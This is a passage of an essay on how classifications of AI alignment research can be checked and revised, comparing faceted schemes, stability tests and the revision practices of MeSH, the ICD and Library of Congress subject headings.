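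That rule would be awkward for alignment. A lie-detection probe is a kind of interpretability method but not a kind of deception, so the rule would forbid linking it to deception, which is the link that someone worried about deception most needs. A map-maker could keep the link and label it "addresses this threat". Zafar inspected random samples and gives no overall error rate, so it is hard to say how often unlabelled links are wrong.

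### Facets

Once a map has labelled links for method and threat, it is close to a faceted classification. The Indian librarian S. R. Ranganathan made this approach famous with the Colon Classification of 1933, which gave librarians separate lists of parts to combine instead of one list of every possible subject. A book about treating tuberculosis of the lungs with X-rays in India in 1950 would get one part each for the organ, disease, treatment, place and date. Ranganathan had to fix the order of the parts because a printed book can stand in only one place on a shelf, but a website can let each reader choose the order.

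Facets also need fewer headings. Four facets with five labels each use only 20 labels to describe 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 combinations. Readers can get different trees by choosing threat first and method second, or the reverse, without anyone having to sort the papers again. Going from a single tree to facets is much harder, because nobody recorded the other labels.

Extra labels bring extra mistakes. If a classifier is right 90% of the time on each of four facets, and its errors are unrelated, all four labels will be right for only about 66% of papers. Someone also has to choose the facets, and that list could itself become entrenched, even though the order of the headings is easy to change. If no facet covers whose preferences a model follows, no reordering will group the papers on that question.

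Software can already build something similar. *TaxoAdapt* classifies papers along several dimensions, such as methods, tasks, evaluation metrics and benchmarks, and expands each taxonomy as new papers arrive. Its taxonomies scored 50.4% higher for coherence than those of competing programs, though language models assigned the scores. An alignment map would probably need other dimensions, such as the threat a paper addresses.

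### Several maps at once

Another option is to keep separate maps of the same papers and study where they differ. *Multiplex coupling* (Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano, 2026) grouped 2,004 management papers twice, into 16 groups by the works they cite and 28 by their keywords. Papers that cited similar works were only slightly more likely to share keywords, with a correlation of 0.17.

The largest group by references contained 434 papers, which cited the same guides to reviewing literature but were spread over nine keyword groups, including leadership, tourism and nursing during the pandemic. A single map that combined references and keywords would probably have scattered these papers or mixed their subjects together. With two maps, a reader can see that the papers share a method but not a subject. Papers on probes could show the same pattern, with similar references but uses ranging from detecting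 deception to medical diagnosis.

The argument for showing people more than one picture also applies to the numbers used in research policy. In *Designing indicators for opening up evaluation*, Ràfols and Stirling (2021) argue that these should be "plural and conditional", meaning that evaluators should see results from several points of view, together with the assumptions behind each.

Ràfols and Stirling distinguish presenting several views from just collecting more data. The 2017 European Innovation Scoreboard combined 27 indicators into a single score for each country. Denmark and Germany had similar scores, which hid their very different strengths. More data had gone in, but readers still got one ranking. Conversely, one dataset can support several views. They describe a comparison of three innovation-studies units with three business schools, using journal rankings, journals' average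 citations, and two ways of adjusting citations for the field. The measures gave strikingly different results.

Decision-makers with several maps may pick whichever one supports what they already wanted to do. If a funder's favourite subject has a 20% chance of looking neglected on any one map, the chance that it looks neglected on at least one of five independent maps is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Real maps overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but each added map gives the funder another chance.

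Something like this happened with the humanities grants, when Justin Fox used ChatGPT to classify grants a second time after the staff's ratings had cleared them.

Ràfols and Stirling reply that evaluators may choose a perspective but should have to justify it. When there is only one indicator, people tend to use it without asking whether it suits the purpose. Ràfols and Stirling also want as few indicators as possible, and think that adding a second is often enough to make people discuss the choice.

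This is a good answer when somebody can demand a justification, but a much weaker one when the choice is hidden, as it was from the scholars who lost their grants. A funder could reduce the problem by announcing which map it will use, and why, before it sees any applications.

### Rebuilding the map with small changes

The makers of any map can rebuild it and see what changes. The simplest way is to change the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. *TriTopic* (2026) reports that standard topic-mapping programs often score only about 0.72 on the adjusted Rand index when only the seed changes. That is fairly close agreement, but some papers will still move between groups for reasons unrelated to their content.

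Aria and colleagues found less agreement. Across three collections of papers, single runs with different seeds scored 0.47 to 0.76 for groups based on references and 0.43 to 0.44 for groups based on vocabulary. They then combined 20 runs by grouping papers together if most runs had, and repeated this until all runs agreed. Maps made this way scored 0.82 to 0.94 for references and 0.76 to 0.80 for vocabulary.

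Other map-makers have used similar tests. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) compared each of its topics with the results from five other seeds to find topics that failed to reappear, not counting those that had only split or merged. *Exploring Topic Trends in COVID-19 Research Literature using Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2025) found consistently high stability, even with more than 25 topics, and used the results to choose 20.

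Changing the seed shows which groups depend on it. It can't show whether the stable groups are useful, since a program that put every paper under one heading would also be stable. Nor does it test the effects of choices that stay the same in every run. Aria and colleagues tested several of these choices on the management papers, one at a time. In their original map, the program linked each paper to its ten most similar papers before forming groups.

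| What they changed | Agreement with the original groups by references | Agreement with the original groups by keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Five similar papers instead of ten | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Twenty similar papers instead of ten | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| A different clustering algorithm | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Only the 1,000 most cited papers | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Titles and abstracts instead of keywords | 0.87 | 0.12 |

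The figure of 0.12 is the most worrying because keywords and abstracts are both sensible evidence of what a paper is about, yet they produced almost unrelated groups. Aria and colleagues say their method can't show which grouping is right.

Much of the change between using five similar papers and using twenty came from groups merging or splitting, so the researchers also looked for features that appeared at all three settings. Of the 36 links between a reference group and a keyword group, 24 appeared at all three.

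They tested this rule on artificial collections whose correct structure they knew because they had created it. They counted how often the program wrongly reported that papers with shared references had spread into several subjects. Of the reports that appeared at every setting, 2.4% were false, compared with 35% of the rest. The rule also threw out 12% of the correct reports, but that seems acceptable given that it removed most of the false ones. A map of alignment could mark its headings in the same way, so that readers know which ones depend on a setting.

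### Another model or another corpus

Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed the categories for TRecursive, the tree of AI safety papers described earlier, and Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted papers into them. The post about it, *LLM taxonomy generator for research*, doesn't compare the finished tree with one built with other models. Replacing one model at a time would show whether the tree depends more on the model that proposes categories or the one that sorts papers.

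The wording of the instructions should vary too. In *Large language models for scholarly ontology generation*, Aggarwal, Salatino and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 1,000 pairs of engineering topics from a professional society's thesaurus and asked whether one topic was broader than the other, narrower, or the same. They scored the models by F1, which combines how many of a model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds. Three of the stronger models scored 0.847, 0.920 and 0.967 out of a possible 1, but changing the prompt sometimes changed a model's score by more than 0.2. A test that changes the model but keeps the same prompt could therefore miss a large source of variation.

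This kind of test is least able to detect a bias that all the models share. If two models each match the thesaurus on 95% of pairs, they must agree with each other on at least 90%. That agreement would show that both reproduce the established hierarchy, and it would be just as high if the hierarchy were a poor one. The concept classifier that Zafar studied is a simpler case, since it imitated Microsoft's and the two would naturally agree. To look for a shared bias, a map-maker could ask people from other fields to group a sample of papers without showing them any headings.

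Changing the corpus tests whether the headings depend on how the papers were collected. TRecursive's papers came mainly from keyword searches. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes another collection, whose developer started with about 350 papers, gathered some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used Claude to pick out about 3,000 on safety.

The two collections are of similar size, so running the same program on both would be a fair test. Headings that appeared in only one tree would probably reflect the search method. The test would miss problems that neither search could find. The citation-based collection has few blog posts, as its developer acknowledges, and TRecursive's papers come mostly from arXiv, so both would largely lack work that exists only on forums.

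### Papers that move and papers that don't fit

After a rebuild, the easiest result to publish is the share of papers that changed category, though calculating it requires a rule for matching old headings to new ones. This overall share can obscure large changes to small headings. If 40 of 2,000 papers move, the share is only 2%, but if 20 of those papers came from a heading that held 40, that heading has lost half its contents. A table of changes for each heading would show this.

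Such a count gives a paper's move from "scheming" to "deceptive alignment" the same weight as a move from "interpretability" to "policy", even though the second changes the paper's neighbours far more. It also misses changes in a heading's meaning when the same papers stay under it. Publishing the share of rebuilds in which each paper stayed under the same heading would be more useful, because readers could then see which papers are on the boundary between headings.

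A map-maker should also publish a list of the papers that fit nowhere. These papers are often not a random sample. Aria and colleagues could use only 1,521 of the 2,272 articles in their collection on disinformation, and their reference-based groups cover only papers whose references OpenAlex had recorded. They note that OpenAlex lacks references more often for papers from less prestigious institutions. A reader who saw only the finished groups might not realize that a third of the articles were missing.

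A list of misfits is informative only if the program flags papers that don't fit, and a language model told to choose a heading will usually choose one. The map-maker can test this by deleting a heading, such as reward hacking, and sorting all the papers again. If the program lists the reward-hacking papers as misfits, the list is probably worth reading. If it files them under robustness, papers on other subjects without a heading may have been misfiled too.

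Growth in the residual category can be an early warning that the field has changed. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 papers are unclassified, and a year later 150 of 2,000 are. The share has risen only from 5% to 7.5%. But if the older papers' classifications haven't changed, 100 of the 1,000 new papers fit no heading, which is 10%, twice the earlier rate. It is therefore better to report the rate for new papers separately.

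A rising rate may mean that a new subject has appeared, but it may also mean that the database has lost some abstracts or that the search has brought in more irrelevant papers. A steady rate doesn't rule out a new subject, since a broad heading such as "evaluation" can absorb one for years. Map-makers can also shrink the residual category by making their other headings vaguer.

### Asking authors where their papers belong

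Authors know things about their papers that a title and abstract may not show. For the probe paper, they could point out that they built the probe only to test the deceptive model, and that interpretability researchers would learn little from it. If many authors objected to having their papers under the same heading, its definition would probably need changing.

No one who has published a map of AI safety seems to have asked a random sample of authors to check where their work was placed. The closest check is OpenAlex's comparison of its classifier with the categories that arXiv authors had chosen, which covered only broad fields. Some maps invite corrections, as *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* does. An open invitation is useful, but the corrections come mainly from people who have already found the map and care enough to reply.

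Authors learned the field's existing divisions as students, so most of them may accept a conventional heading even if a better one is possible. Some will prefer whichever heading attracts more money. Authors will also agree with a heading more often if they are asked "Is this acceptable?" than if they are asked to choose among three plausible headings in random order, with space to suggest another. The suggestions may be the most valuable part, especially if authors who don't know one another propose the same missing heading.

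## Who revises a classification, how often and at what cost

A classification that is easy to revise can still stay the same for years if nobody is responsible for revising it, or if every change disrupts comparisons between one year's figures and the next. Librarians and health statisticians have dealt with both problems for more than a century, and three of their classifications handle them quite differently. Medical Subject Headings (MeSH) are the terms the US National Library of Medicine uses to index papers in its MEDLINE database. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), now in its 11th revision, is the World Health Organization's list of diseases and causes of death. Libraries around the world use the Library of Congress Subject Headings to describe what books are about.

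| | Who may propose a change | Who decides | How long it takes | What happens to old records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeSH | Anyone, through a suggestion form | The National Library of Medicine | Changes take effect once a year | The library updates renamed headings but rarely adds new concepts to old papers |
| ICD-11 | Anyone with an account on WHO's website | WHO, with two advisory committees | It varies, and approved changes wait for the next release | Past deaths normally keep the codes they had |
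| Library of Congress | Its own cataloguers, cooperating libraries, and the public by email | A policy division of the Library | Usually a few months, but anything from eight days to several years | Each library changes its own records |

### A yearly update that leaves some papers behind

According to an archived form from 2012, the National Library of Medicine required people who suggested a MeSH term to say how often they had come across the concept, and asked them for authoritative citations, particularly if the concept was new. The library then considered "literary warrant", or whether enough had been published to justify a heading, and whether indexers could apply the term consistently. These tests are sensible for a database of published papers, but they are hard to pass for a problem that few people have written about.

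The National Library of Medicine makes each year's changes to its MeSH vocabulary all at once. In 2022 it planned to stop adding fully indexed papers on 1 December and finish the update by the middle of the month (National Library of Medicine, 2022). It also edits existing records to match the new vocabulary (National Library of Medicine, *Annual MeSH Processing for 2025*, 2024), so a search for a renamed heading should find older papers too.

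When MeSH gains a new concept, the National Library of Medicine doesn't usually re-index old papers under it, according to MSK Library, which serves a cancer centre in New York. Suppose MeSH added a heading for deception by AI systems in 2027. Papers from 2024 would keep their existing headings, and a chart based on the new heading would show the subject starting in 2027. A careful searcher can work around this, because MeSH records may include notes on a heading's history and on how indexers previously handled the subject. The online browser also links to the previous year's vocabulary, according to the National Library of Medicine's *MEDLINE Data Changes—2022* (2021).

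### Proposing a change to the ICD

Anyone with an account on WHO's maintenance website can comment on ICD-11 or propose a change to it. A proposal might alter a definition, add or delete a disease, or move a disease elsewhere in the classification. According to a 2023 presentation to the US advisory committee NCVHS, WHO considers only complete proposals. Reviewers check whether a proposal is scientifically and statistically valid and whether the change would be useful. Two committees advise WHO, one on classification and statistics and the other on medicine and science.

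These requirements discourage careless suggestions, but they favour people who know how to write a proposal. The Canadian Institute for Health Information offers to check drafts before they go to WHO, according to its *ICD-11 change request form*.

Individuals do use the system. *A round up of updates on ICD-11*, a post on Dx Revision Watch, is by someone who used it to propose removing "benign" from "benign myalgic encephalomyelitis", a name for an illness closely associated with chronic fatigue syndrome. The post also discusses a note instructing coders not to file these illnesses under "bodily distress disorder", a psychiatric diagnosis. WHO approved the note and added it to its working version in January 2020, but later that year it was still missing from the released version. The delay has a purpose, since hospitals and statistical offices can't work from a list that changes every week.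 But it means a patient can get a change approved and still have the old classification on their form.

### The dispute over "Illegal aliens"

Until the second half of the twentieth century, only the Library of Congress's own cataloguers could propose subject headings. The Library now accepts proposals from cooperating libraries and suggestions from the public, and staff in its policy division decide on them at regular meetings. In *Library of Congress*, the librarian Fox (2026) says the normal procedure includes three weeks for comments. Most revisions take a few months, and complicated ones can take six months or more.

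The best-known dispute concerned the heading "Illegal aliens". The Library of Congress had introduced it as "Aliens, Illegal" in 1980 and reversed the words in 1993. Students at Dartmouth College found the heading while doing research, and in summer 2014 they and the college's librarians asked the Library to change it to "Undocumented immigrants". The Library refused in February 2015, partly because legal reference works such as *Black's Law Dictionary* used the existing term. The Wikipedia article *Illegal aliens (Library of Congress Subject Heading)* gives these dates and most of the later ones.

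The American Library Association backed the students' request in January 2016, and in March the Library of Congress agreed to replace "illegal aliens", though not with the students' wording. It planned to use "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration" instead. The Library's reasons were that "illegal aliens" had become pejorative and that "aliens" could also mean beings from another planet. Roll Call's *Library of Congress to Stop Using Term ‘Illegal Aliens’* (2016) reported that about 6,900 catalogue records would need revising.

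C&RL News' *Washington Hotline* describes the Library of Congress's change to its "illegal alien" heading as part of a routine proposal to update nearly 100 headings. Within weeks, Representative Diane Black introduced a bill to stop it. Republicans then used the Library's funding bill to instruct it to keep the old heading. Democrats tried to defeat the instruction in committee and lost 25 to 24, according to PBS's *GOP reinstates usage of illegal alien in Library of Congress records*. Congress had never before interfered with a subject heading.

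The final law required the Library to publish its process for changing headings, which is reasonable to ask of any classification, but didn't require it to keep the old wording. The Library was free to change the heading but left it alone until 2021. The attack from Congress is the most likely explanation for the delay, since the Library had already decided to drop the heading.

More than 40 libraries and library systems changed the heading in their own catalogues before the Library did. In November 2021 the Library announced the replacements, "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration", which took effect in December, about seven and a half years after the first petition. Senators Ted Cruz and Mike Braun called the decision "Orwellian", while some librarians complained that the new wording was still dehumanizing. As of March 2026, the Wikipedia article listed no further change.

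Changing one disputed word also affected which books appear together. GPO's *Discontinuing Use of the Subject Headings “Aliens” and “Illegal Aliens”*, a notice to US government libraries, explains that "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration" together replace "Illegal aliens". A book about undocumented farm workers now gets both headings. A search for only "Noncitizens" lists it with books about foreign students and other legal residents, while a search for only "Illegal immigration" lists it with books on border policy. The Library of Congress kept "Illegal aliens" in its record as a cross-reference, so people who search for the old term can still find its replacement.

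### Eight days for Lake America

The Library can revise headings much faster. On 27 August 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call Lake Ontario "Lake America". The Library scheduled the new heading on 3 September, announced the next day that it would not take comments, and approved the change on 11 September. In 2025 it had allowed less than a day for comments on 45 revisions connected with renaming the Gulf of Mexico and Denali.

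In its defence, the Library normally follows the US Board on Geographic Names. But Fox points out that the Library also instructs cataloguers to consult other authorities, and that its headings use "Great Britain" where the board uses "United Kingdom". Meanwhile, ordinary proposals could wait a long time. The Library of Congress' *Tentative Monthly List 05 LCSH (May 2025)* (2025), which includes a proposal to rename "African American History Month" as "Black History Month", was open for comments until 23 March 2026.

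A comment period gives little protection if the institution can cancel it whenever a change is politically urgent. Libraries that disliked the result could use a different heading. Canada's national library announced on 25 September that it would use its own, "Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)", according to Librarianship.ca's *Library and Archives Canada adds “Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)”* (2026). But catalogues that used to share a heading then no longer match. Fox adds that some libraries lack the staff or software to change headings locally, so they have to accept whatever the Library of Congress chooses.

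### When a new classification breaks a trend

Even a revision that everyone wants can make old and new figures impossible to compare. If recorded deaths from a disease fall by 30% in the year a new classification takes effect, the disease may have become less deadly, or coders may have started filing the same deaths elsewhere. Health statisticians separate the two by classifying one set of deaths under both systems. For each cause of death *i*, they calculate a comparability ratio:

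*C*ᵢ = deaths assigned to cause *i* under the new system / deaths assigned to it under the old system

The United States began using the ICD's 10th revision for deaths in 1999. To prepare for the change, *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) used 1,852,671 death certificates from 1996, about 80% of that year's total. Coders had already classified these deaths under the ninth revision, and the researchers classified them again under the tenth, mostly with software. A ratio of 1 between the two counts for a cause of death means that the change had no net effect on that count.

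For influenza and pneumonia the ratio was 0.6982, so 1,000 deaths under the old system became about 698 under the new one. The drop came mainly from a new rule for choosing the underlying cause when a certificate lists several conditions. Pneumonia often develops in people who are already seriously ill, and if a certificate mentioned both a stroke and pneumonia, coders using the new rules were more likely to choose the stroke. Influenza on its own hardly changed, with a ratio of 1.0088.

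Washington State used its own figures to show why this matters. It recorded 1,717 deaths from pneumonia and influenza in 1998, under the old system, and 1,258 in 1999, under the new one. That looks like a fall of 27%. To make the years comparable, a statistician multiplies the older figure by the ratio:

1,717 × 0.6982 ≈ 1,199

Deaths therefore rose by about 5%, from 1,199 to 1,258. An official who compared the original counts might have mistaken the effect of a change in coding rules for the effect of a vaccination campaign.

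The correction measures only the net change, so a ratio near 1 can hide many deaths moving between categories. Cancer had a ratio of 1.0068, although a substantial number of deaths entered the category and others left it. CDC, the US public health agency, also warns that a national ratio may not suit a particular age group, race or sex, because causes of death differ between groups.

A ratio can also go out of date. For Alzheimer's disease it was 1.55 in the 1996 sample, mainly because the tenth revision included deaths that the ninth had classified as "presenile dementia". Doctors were reporting more of those deaths every year, and Anderson and colleagues estimated that the ratio was at least 1.69 for deaths in 1998 and could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999. Anyone who applied the 1996 ratio to later years would have mistaken part of the coding change for a real increase in deaths from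 the disease.

The sample was also not random. The software rejected about a fifth of the year's certificates, and staff had time to code only 13,703 of these by hand, so most of the difficult cases were missing. This seems to have made little difference for influenza and pneumonia, since CDC's *Comparability Ratio* later gave a figure of 0.6974.

These costs help explain why countries don't change classifications more often. The United States used most early revisions of the ICD for about ten years each, but kept the ninth for 20. Anderson and colleagues say new revisions are expensive for the federal and state governments and disrupt statistics, but are necessary to keep up with medicine.

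### Whether a catalogue can be corrected

Emily Drabinski, a former president of the American Library Association, doubts that there was a right heading to find when students, librarians and members of Congress argued about "Illegal aliens". According to LLRX's *Classification as Colonization*, she argues that catalogues contain bias and disguise it as technical objectivity. A correction replaces one contestable choice with another, and it can make the disguise more convincing because readers may assume that librarians have dealt with the problem. On this view, librarians should show readers that people made the categories and can dispute them.

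The history of the heading gives this argument some support. "Noncitizens" is less insulting than "Illegal aliens", but it still defines people by a status they lack. "Illegal immigration" mainly emphasizes breaking the law, and "Undocumented immigrants" missing papers.

Many librarians would reply that some headings are still worse than others, and that people see them every day. The American Library Association's *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive ‘Illegal aliens’ Subject Headings* (2021) called the old terms "outdated and dehumanizing" and praised the new ones for matching common usage better. In August 2026 the librarian Sanford Berman, at 92, was still typing letters to the Library of Congress, including one about Lake Ontario that began "DON'T DO IT." A student who finds an insulting label in a catalogue gets little comfort from learning that every label is disputable, and most people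 search without a librarian there to explain it.

The reply is a convincing reason to change bad headings, but it doesn't answer Drabinski's point about what readers should see afterwards. A library can change a heading and also show its history. The Library of Congress already does a little of this. Its *Tentative Monthly List 09 LCSH 2 (September 2026)* (2026) has a record that keeps "Ontario, Lake" as a former heading and notes the month of the change. The note doesn't give the reason or mention that anyone objected.

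Headings in alignment research are rarely offensive, so the case for correcting them urgently is weaker. A bad heading can still do harm by hiding papers or making a problem look solved. Drabinski's argument applies with little change, because readers can easily mistake a language model's label on thousands of papers for a measurement.

### Rules for a map of alignment research

The makers of alignment maps could borrow several practices from libraries and health statistics. People already use most of these practices elsewhere, but nobody seems to have tested whether they prevent entrenchment.

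| Practice | Experience elsewhere | Status for alignment maps |
|---|---|---|
| Dated versions | Routine for MeSH and the ICD | Some maps already have them |
| A published reason for each change | Partial: ICD-11 proposers have to justify a change | Mostly a proposal |
| A route for objections | Routine for ICD-11 and the Library of Congress, with mixed results | Some maps invite corrections, but a formal procedure is only a proposal |
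| Double classification at each change | Tested in death statistics, where it corrects false trends | OpenAlex has published old and new topics for the same works, but for alignment maps it is only a proposal |
| An expiry date | None in MeSH, the ICD or the Library of Congress headings | Only a proposal |

Dated versions are the easiest to adopt. The *Shallow review* already publishes a new taxonomy each year, and OpenAlex froze its old topic assignments when it changed its classifier. Each version of a machine-made map should also include the list of papers, the prompts and the names of the models. If a model's developer has withdrawn it, readers can't tell from the headings alone why a paper moved to another category in 2027.

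Old versions of a taxonomy need to be kept where their owner can't easily delete them. In *Invitation to sign two open letters to the Library of Congress*, librarians complain that the Library gave a month's notice in January 2026 before it stopped adding one part of its headings to new records. They also worry that it may delete documentation and old heading records. Whoever maintains an alignment taxonomy could prevent this worry by depositing copies with a university archive.

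Reasons for changing a taxonomy should be specific enough for someone to dispute. A reader can check the papers behind "We merged scheming with deceptive alignment because 45 of the 50 papers fitted both", but "We updated the taxonomy to reflect the field" gives them nothing to check. Whoever maintains the taxonomy should also record rejected proposals, since a heading that five people have requested separately may be worth adding even if each request looked weak.

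An objections process needs a deadline for replies and a rule that the map-maker can't suspend the process for convenience. It should also require less evidence than MeSH does. A researcher who thinks a map is missing a problem may have only an argument and an example, because the complaint is that papers on the problem don't exist yet. The map-maker could put such problems on a separate list of proposed headings, where readers and funders would see them before the first paper appeared. Someone would have to read every proposal, including some bad ones.

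People who object to a classification should also be able to replace it with their own version. Some libraries replaced the subject heading "Illegal aliens" on their own because they controlled their catalogues. Someone who disagrees with an alignment map can do the same only if its makers publish their data and code, as the *Shallow review* does.

### Classifying the same papers twice

Classifying papers twice costs much less than classifying deaths twice. Suppose that a map-maker changes its headings in 2027 and classifies the same random sample of 1,000 papers under the old scheme and the new one. Interpretability has 200 papers under the old scheme and 150 under the new, a ratio of 0.75. If the 2026 map showed 400 new interpretability papers and the 2027 map shows 330, the subject probably grew by 10% even though the count fell, because the 2026 count would have been about 300 (400 ×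 0.75) under the new scheme.

A team that reclassifies all the older papers in its map doesn't need a ratio between old and new counts for its own charts, but the ratio would still help people who quoted the old counts in a grant application or report.

Machine-made maps have a complication that death statistics mostly avoid, since a map-maker may replace the headings and the language model at the same time. It could separate the effects by sorting the sample three times:

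| Headings | Model | Papers under deception | Ratio to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 100 | |
| Old | New | 120 | 1.20 |
| New | New | 90 | 0.75 |

In these invented figures, the new model found more papers on deception, but the new headings then moved even more of them elsewhere. The overall ratio of 0.90 looks like a small change because the two effects partly cancel out. The sample should be random and, unlike the sample of death certificates, include papers that are hard for the software to place, because those are the most likely to move.

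### Expiry dates

With an expiry date, a map or a heading on it would stop being current on a fixed day unless someone renewed it and gave a reason, so keeping a heading would take some effort. Usually, a heading stays until someone makes the effort to remove it, and "Illegal aliens" lasted for years after the Library of Congress had decided to drop it.

Renewal could easily go wrong. It might become a formality that whoever maintains the classification completes every two years. If it depended on the number of papers, small subjects such as agent foundations would be the first to disappear. Frequent replacement also makes comparisons over long periods less reliable for anyone who has only the published counts and ratios. If a count is converted through five revisions and each ratio is 5% too high, the result will be about 28% too high (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28).

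A cautious version would let the map expire but keep it online with a notice that it was out of date, and papers would keep their identifiers and earlier labels. The map-maker would renew any heading whose problem still mattered, even if it had few papers. Two years seems a reasonable period to try, since a yearly deadline might leave no time to deal with objections and ten years would cover most of the history of language models.

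An expiry date would work only if the people who rely on a map heeded it. A funder that had copied the 2026 headings into its application form could keep using them after the map expired. When it adopted them, the funder could instead promise to review the form on the expiry date and to publish its reasons if it kept the headings.
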